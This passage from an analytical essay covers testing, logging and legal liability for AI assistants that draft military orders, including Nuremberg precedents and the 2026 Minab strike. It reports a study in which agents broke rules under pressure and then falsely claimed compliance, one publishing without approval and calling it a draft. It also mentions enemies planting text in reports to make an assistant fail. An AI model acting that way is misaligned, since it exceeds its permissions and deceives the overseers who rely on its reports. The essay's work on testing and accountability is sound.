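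At a violation rate of 1 percent, an assistant that does 200 tasks in a shift would break a rule about twice a shift. To bring the bound down to one violation in 10,000 tasks, the brigade would need 30,000 runs without a violation. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours on one copy of the assistant, or about two days on 100 copies. That is practical in simulation, but much less so if officers have to play the releaser and the collection manager.

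A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1.6 percent. If developers then fix the fault, they shouldn't simply count the other 299 runs towards the new version's record, because the fix may have changed how the assistant behaves elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. An enemy who can plant text in reports will look for the task on which the assistant fails most often. The assistant might break a rule in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary tasks but every time it reads one particular sentence, so testers have to search for such sentences separately.

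### Why memory weakens the result

Three hundred runs may give much less information than 300 independent trials would. Suppose the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each 30 times. If the scenario almost entirely determines what the assistant does, they have in effect run ten trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere between 1 and 26 percent, but if every run is clean, the testers can't estimate how strongly the repeats depend on one another, because all the results are the same.

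Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this problem for a nuclear plant's safety system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that the assumption sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a difference too large to ignore. A headquarters can reduce the risk by writing 300 different scenarios instead of repeating the same ten.

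Memory can also make the results misleading. Suppose an officer tells the assistant in the fifth run to ask before it messages a battalion, and it stores the instruction. The next 295 runs then test an assistant that has this instruction, and another brigade's copy without it may behave worse. Clearing the memory before every run makes the runs more independent, but then the testers learn only about a fresh assistant, while the one at the river may have three weeks of stored notes.

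A compromise is to start the runs from several saved memories, such as an empty one, one from a quiet week and one from the end of a long exercise. Testers can also change one stored item at a time, keeping everything else the same, to see which items affect the assistant's behaviour.

Testing also has to continue after the assistant enters service. One method in the review is to keep a frozen copy of the assistant that passed testing and give it a sample of each day's real inputs. If the working assistant starts to propose drone moves that the frozen copy doesn't, its memory may have changed its behaviour, although normal variation between runs could also be the cause. The comparison won't reveal faults that both copies share. Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to have expiry conditions and a named owner. A brigade could require new tests after a month, or as soon as it adds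 a tool. It is still unclear how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests.

### What a log must hold

Testers and anyone who later has to reconstruct why a unit moved need a separate record of each run, because the assistant's own report can be false. Lee and colleagues had a model classify the final reports from 178 runs in which agents had broken a rule under pressure. In 60 of them, about a third, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. One agent published a status update to thousands of subscribers without the required approval, then reported that the update was still a draft.

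The log should come from the software that runs the tools. In their medical evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues place the recorder between the model and its tools so that a misled agent can't alter the record. Each entry gives the time, who or what acted, the type of event, the tool and its exact inputs. When the software refuses a call, it also has to record the rule and the evidence behind the refusal.

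No public military standard appears to set out what a command assistant's log must contain. For the river brigade, a useful one would hold at least the following:

| Record | Order | Sensor retasking | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The division's order, the plans officer's transcript and the map data | The list of requirements, drone positions and units that rely on each watch | The source reports, with the time of each observation |
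| Version | The model, its instructions and its memory when it wrote the draft | The same, plus the scheduling program and its weights | The same, plus the message template |
| Tool calls | The route calculation, including "30 km at 24 km/h" | The drone, place and time requested, and any refused calls | The addressees, classification and precedence that the assistant chose |
| Edits | The planner's change from 01:45 to 01:30 | The collection manager's change to the route | The releaser's restored warning that the river is rising |
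| Approver | The officer who approved it, and the version on that officer's screen | The collection manager, or the standing rule that allowed the call | The releaser, and how long the message was open |
| Time | When the staff shared and signed it, and when each battalion first opened it | When the drone left, and when the battalion learned of it | When the assistant queued it, the officer released it and the recipient opened it |

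The permission rules in force at the time belong in every log too, because an officer may have raised a level for one watch.

Storing complete logs is unlikely to be a problem. The median transcript of a run under pressure in *Unfinished-Bench* was 169 kilobytes, so 200 tasks of that length would fill about 34 megabytes. Secrecy is a bigger concern, because a complete log contains the brigade's plans, its sources and the reasons for its choices. An enemy who captured the log would learn more from it than from the order alone.

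If the log also keeps every response from the model and its tools, investigators can replay a run step by step. They will see that the assistant had a two-day-old drone image when it proposed the northern site, but not whether the image caused the proposal. To find out, they can run the task again, perhaps 20 times with the image and 20 times without it. If the assistant proposes the northern site 18 times with the image and twice without it, the image probably influenced the proposal.

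## Who answers for an order that AI drafted and an officer signed

Investigators who replay an assistant's work may learn that an old drone image led to a bad order, but they still have to decide who is responsible for it. If the order was unlawful, an officer might be liable for ordering a crime, for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, or for breach of military duty. A prosecutor has to prove different things for each of these.

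### Ordering, supervising and doing one's duty

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers anyone who orders a crime that is then carried out or attempted. Under article 30, the person must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. An officer who orders artillery fire on a building, knowing it is an ordinary working hospital, meets that test.

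Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes they did not order if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing them and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or report them. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has a similar rule, and article 87 obliges commanders to prevent and report breaches. The United States is party to neither treaty but accepts the principle of command responsibility.

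Breach of duty is mostly a matter for national military law. US law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent, and commanders can also reprimand or remove officers. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States called this a "tragic incident". Military investigators found that personnel had unintentionally broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

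Under article 25, signing an AI draft counts first as ordering. The draft becomes an order when an officer issues it, and the article applies the same way whether the officer typed the text, dictated it or accepted it from a captain or a program.

An officer can't be held liable under command responsibility for failing to supervise the assistant, because that doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime. Software can't form criminal intent, so it can't commit one. The ICC can try only natural persons, and article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under a commander's control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute still applies to the people around the assistant. If a brigade commander knowingly signs an order to shell a hospital, the division commander who should have known and did nothing may be liable too.

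The ICC can convict a commander for failing to notice a subordinate's crime, but it generally can't convict an officer who carelessly signs an order without realising that it directs an attack on civilians. If software counted as a subordinate, that officer could be held to the stricter standard for commanders.

### Two Nuremberg judgments on staff work

The law on drafting comes largely from two American military tribunals that tried German generals at Nuremberg in 1948. In the High Command case, the judges rejected staff officers' argument that a commander alone was responsible for orders given in the commander's name. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), they held that a staff officer commits a crime by putting a criminal idea into the form of a military order, or by personally seeing that the order reaches the units that will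 carry it out.

The judges reasoned that an idea has no effect on distant troops until somebody turns it into a proper order, so staff officers are "an indispensable link in the chain of their final execution". Several defendants had testified that they softened their superiors' wishes for the sake of legality and humanity. The judges replied that officers with that much freedom could also use it for other purposes, so they were not mere transcribers. They convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the armed forces' senior lawyer, who had helped to draft an order that let officers have civilian suspects shot without trial.

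The judges limited staff officers' liability for what happened in a command. A chief of staff who took no part in a criminal order was not guilty of the resulting crimes, because only the commander had authority over the troops. The chief of staff signed most orders "by order" of a commander who might never have seen them. The judges presumed that such orders represented the commander's will unless the commander repudiated them.

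Eight months earlier, the tribunal in the Hostages case had acquitted two chiefs of staff who served in the Balkans. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records that one of them, Hermann Foertsch, knew of mass shootings of hostages and distributed some of the orders that led to them. The judges gave weight to his lack of command authority and his attempts to have some unlawful orders withdrawn or softened. They found no act from which they could infer criminal intent, and held that knowing about crimes was not enough to convict him.

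Kurt von Geitner's role was closer to that of an AI drafter. His commander, General Paul Bader, made all decisions on reprisals himself, after a legal officer had examined each case and reported to him. Von Geitner then prepared the order and initialed or signed it to approve its form. The judges considered these orders unlawful, but they accepted that von Geitner had opposed the policy, and they found no proof of guilty intent.

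The judges in the High Command case called the Hostages acquittals sound law but confined them to their facts, which partly explain the difference between the two cases. Von Geitner formally prepared decisions that Bader had already made with a lawyer's advice, while the High Command judges thought the staff officers they tried had contributed much of the detail themselves. The Hostages tribunal also believed that armies could lawfully execute hostages under narrow conditions, which made it harder to infer guilt from handling such an order. The Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking outright in 1949.

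The High Command rule is in some tension with the acquittals of von Geitner and Foertsch. Read literally, it would cover von Geitner, who put unlawful decisions into the form of orders. Foertsch even thought that one of the orders his headquarters distributed was unlawful, and the later tribunal declared that order criminal. A staff officer who knowingly drafted a criminal order today would be unwise to rely on the acquittals.

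### When the drafter is a machine

If a plans officer tells an AI assistant to write an order to shoot prisoners, that officer and the officer who signs the order could both be guilty. The High Command rule covers orders that a staff officer prepares "either himself or through subordinates", and using software is hardly a better excuse than using a clerk.

The harder case is an order with an unlawful part that no person intended. An assistant might take a building from an old record and add it to a list of targets, or turn "stop anyone helping the enemy cross" into "engage anyone near the bank". No human drafter had a guilty mind, so only the people who checked, signed or passed on the text are left to answer for it. The reworded order is dangerous even if each word has an innocent reading. In the High Command case, the judges held commanders responsible if they passed on, without adding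 safeguards, an order whose terms would lead troops to apply it illegally.

In the Nuremberg Trials Project's record of the closing speeches, von Geitner's lawyer compared a chief of staff to a court clerk, who isn't responsible for the sentence. The comparison was too generous to an officer with years of training. It seems to fit a drafting program better, except that an AI assistant may also choose which facts the commander sees, whereas a clerk only writes down a sentence the judge has already chosen.

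The High Command judges also held that a senior commander may assume that "responsible subordinates" will carry out the details lawfully. This is reasonable partly because the subordinates know the law and can go to prison for breaking it. Neither is true of software, so a signer should arguably have less right to trust an AI draft than a captain's. No court appears to have decided this. If a captain has checked the draft and put their name to it, the commander can again rely on a responsible subordinate, at least for the parts the captain checked.

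### One order in three versions

Suppose the brigade's assistant drafts an order for artillery to hit five buildings near the southern crossing site at 03:30. It lists the fourth as an engineer depot, based on a five-year-old record. The building is now a clinic full of patients, and the enemy does not use it. The commander signs the order, and the strike kills patients.

In the first version, the intelligence officer has told the commander that the building is a clinic, but the commander signs anyway because changing the fire plan would take an hour. The commander has ordered a war crime, and the AI draft is no defence. If the gunners believed they were shelling a depot, prosecutors could also charge the commander with committing the crime through other people. Article 25 allows that even when those people are innocent.

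In the second version, a note beside the entry gives the record's age and mentions a recent report of ambulances outside. If the commander reads the note, sees the risk and signs anyway, that is recklessness. If the commander never reads it, although a careful officer would have, that is negligence. The result depends on which law applies:

| Law | State of mind required | A commander who saw the note and signed |
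|---|---|---|
| ICC | Intent and knowledge. Judges have generally held that awareness of a risk is not enough | Probably not guilty of ordering the attack |
| UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow from the order | Guilty if the commander realised the building was very likely a clinic |
| Germany | Intent can include accepting a result that one recognises as possible | Possibly guilty, if the commander accepted that the building might be a clinic |
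| US military law | Varies by charge, and negligence is enough for dereliction | Likely guilty of dereliction, and possibly of a homicide offence |

National laws also differ on supervision. Germany treats a commander's negligent failure to supervise subordinates as a separate, lesser offence, while under the Rome Statute a commander who should have known about subordinates' crimes is responsible for the crimes themselves. The High Command judges required greater fault than either, "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence".

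Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The commander in the second version could have had a drone check the clinic in ten minutes, so they very probably broke this rule, whether or not they committed a crime. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, although the protocol doesn't bind it.

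An officer can't always escape responsibility by leaving reports unread. Walter Kuntze, another defendant in the Hostages case, said he had never heard of certain killings under his command. The judges pointed to the reports his headquarters had received. "He cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him," they wrote, and they convicted him. An investigator at the river would therefore want to check the log to see whether the note was on the commander's screen, and for how long.

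In the third version, the patients moved in after dark the evening before. No report mentions them, and a drone image taken an hour before the signature shows nothing unusual. A commander who has checked the reports and the image hasn't committed a crime or neglected a duty, and has probably satisfied article 57. If a forward observer then sees stretchers at the door, article 57 requires someone to cancel or suspend the attack. If nobody sees any sign of the patients, they die and nobody is guilty, which could also happen if a human had drafted the order.

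The third version becomes much less comfortable if a report about the ambulances had reached the headquarters but the assistant left it out of the commander's summary. The commander could not reasonably have known about them, even though the headquarters had the information. In Kuntze's case, the judges could infer his knowledge from reports that people had sent him. It is harder to infer that a commander knew of one report among 2,000 that software had set aside.

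The assistant also lets a staff check more. It can search five years of reports for a single building in seconds, while a staff without one might need a day. A commander who had that tool and did not ask for the search would have a weaker excuse than one who never had it. Blanchard and Bruun note that it is unsettled how far users may rely on AI to meet their legal obligations.

### A gap, or the wrong person to blame

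Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody to hold responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow held that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war. He argued that programmers can't foresee everything a learning weapon will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so using such weapons is wrong.

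A signed order leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, because an officer had the chance to refuse it. In the first two versions, there is somebody to blame. The gap is larger when a report disappears before anyone sees it, or when a battalion acts on an unsigned draft. In those cases, no officer has ordered anything unlawful, but people could still die because a convoy is in the wrong place.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control.

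The officer with 240 drafts to release in eight hours could easily end up in this position. Someone else decided how many drafts the assistant would produce, how many officers would check them and whether the source reports would appear beside each one. Punishing that officer after a disaster would leave the next one with the same workload.

Commanders already answer for work they did not do, which gives armies a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible for an order that AI drafted. A brigade commander signs pages that captains wrote from figures that sergeants collected. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship runs aground while the captain is asleep. On this view, an AI draft is more work of the same kind, and an officer who doesn't want to answer for it shouldn't sign it.

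I find no reason in the doctrine to exempt AI drafts from that rule, but it settles less than it first appears to.

Answering for an order can mean explaining it, losing a command or going to prison. An army can impose the first two on a commander who did nothing wrong, but a criminal court can convict only someone who was personally at fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance. That would give the victims' families someone to question, but accepting responsibility doesn't make that person guilty of a war crime. Being in command justifies blaming the signer only if they had a fair chance to do the job. When the workload made proper checking impossible, the commander who set that workload should answer as well.

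### The people who built and approved the tool

Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that lawyers should stop looking for human control at one fixed point. She argues that human control extends from the decision to invest in a system, through its development and use, to evaluation afterwards. That is a sensible way to look for causes, but criminal liability gets harder to prove the further someone is from the attack.

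Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that sells a general drafting tool to an army would rarely have that purpose. Some other courts have required only that the person knew they were assisting a crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted two executives whose firm supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because they knew how the SS was using it. An engineer who left a bug in a target database would have no such knowledge.

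Civil claims face other obstacles. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Developers of a command assistant could expect similar protection in American courts, at least for its use in battle.

The officials who approve an assistant for use may know things that the signer doesn't. Suppose tests found that it dropped the date from one target record in ten, and the colonel who approved it never told the brigades. The colonel did not order the attack on the clinic and probably lacked the intent required for a war crime, but a charge of dereliction would be plausible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement. That would help investigators, but it could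 also formally assign that person the blame for failures they had little control over, unless someone else answers for the tool's approval and the staffing around it.

A legal review before fielding might catch such problems earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A program that drafts leave rosters is clearly none of these. Software that ranks targets and matches them to munitions is much more plausibly a means of warfare, and a procedure for approving hundreds of its proposals a day could count as a method. A tool that writes operation orders falls between these cases, and states have not agreed on which tools the article covers.

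The most useful question for the reviewing lawyers would be whether officers can still meet their duty to verify targets at the speed the tool makes possible. They would have to repeat the review whenever the assistant changed significantly. Article 82 separately requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and a lawyer can examine the order itself even if nobody reviewed the software.

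### What the state owes

The responsible state is easier to identify than a guilty individual. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land war and article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. It couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that a program had written the order, because the brigade issued the order and the brigade's artillery fired.

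Someone still has to establish a violation. In the third version of the clinic order, the state could argue that its officers took every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the ban on attacking civilians. If no violation is established, victims may depend on voluntary payments. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability.

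Crootof has proposed closing this gap with "war torts", under which states would compensate civilians for certain wartime harms even when no one has committed a war crime. This would suit AI errors because families wouldn't have to prove what an officer knew or why a model left out a report. But states would have to agree to pay, and most have shown little interest in expanding their liability.

### Minab and the missing inquiry

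No inquiry published in 2026 appears to have examined an AI-written order, or other AI-written staff work, that contributed to an unlawful or mistaken attack. The closest candidate is the US investigation of the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Lawmakers demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter of 13 July from Senator Schiff's office (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold it until after 3 November at the earliest. The investigation does not appear to have been released since.

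Press accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. In that account, over-reliance on AI was one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. This is a smaller role than the headline suggests, and it involved targeting software rather than a drafted order.

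AI-written material could still have played a part. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. No public evidence connects such a document to Minab. Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

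The more important disagreement for liability is over who knew the intelligence was old. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who flagged changes at the site in 2019 in a note that nobody saw. That resembles the clinic report that never reached the commander, and it would direct attention to the people who ran the databases. But three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That is closer to the commander who reads the note about ambulances and signs anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using such old data was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both accounts could be true of different people, so an investigator would have to establish what each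 person had seen before the launch.
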